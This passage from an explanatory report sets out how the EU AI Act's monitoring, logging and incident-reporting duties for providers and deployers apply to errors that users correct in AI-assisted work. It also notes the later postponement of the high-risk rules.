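The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after a product goes on sale, which might seem to solve part of this problem. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organization that uses the system in its work. In the earlier example, the vendor would be the provider and the city office the deployer.

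The monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the law's Annex III. A general tool for translating, programming or drafting letters would usually be in neither group.

The law does not require deployers of covered systems to keep a full record of errors. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system and, "where relevant, inform providers". The European Commission's summary, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, adds that they must report risks and incidents and keep logs for at least six months. But logs of the system's operation need not include the text that a person later corrected and signed.

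Providers have a more active duty. Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72*, they must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. A provider could cite this duty when asking its customers for audit results, but the rule does not require every customer to hand over drafts, edits or an error rate.

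The rules on serious incidents won't capture errors that users repair in time. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident must lead to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Monitoring of police systems is also limited, since a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* says that monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement.

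The EU has also postponed most of the high-risk rules. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 8, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the uses in Annex III apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives an earlier date, August 2, 2026, for the monitoring and incident-reporting duties of some providers of AI in regulated products. Even on that reading, the deployers' duties in Article 26 do not start earlier.

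The Act also leaves EU data protection law in force and lets member states give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. A provider that wants to collect drafts and edits from a customer's staff must therefore satisfy those rules too, and may find it easier to ask for audit results.
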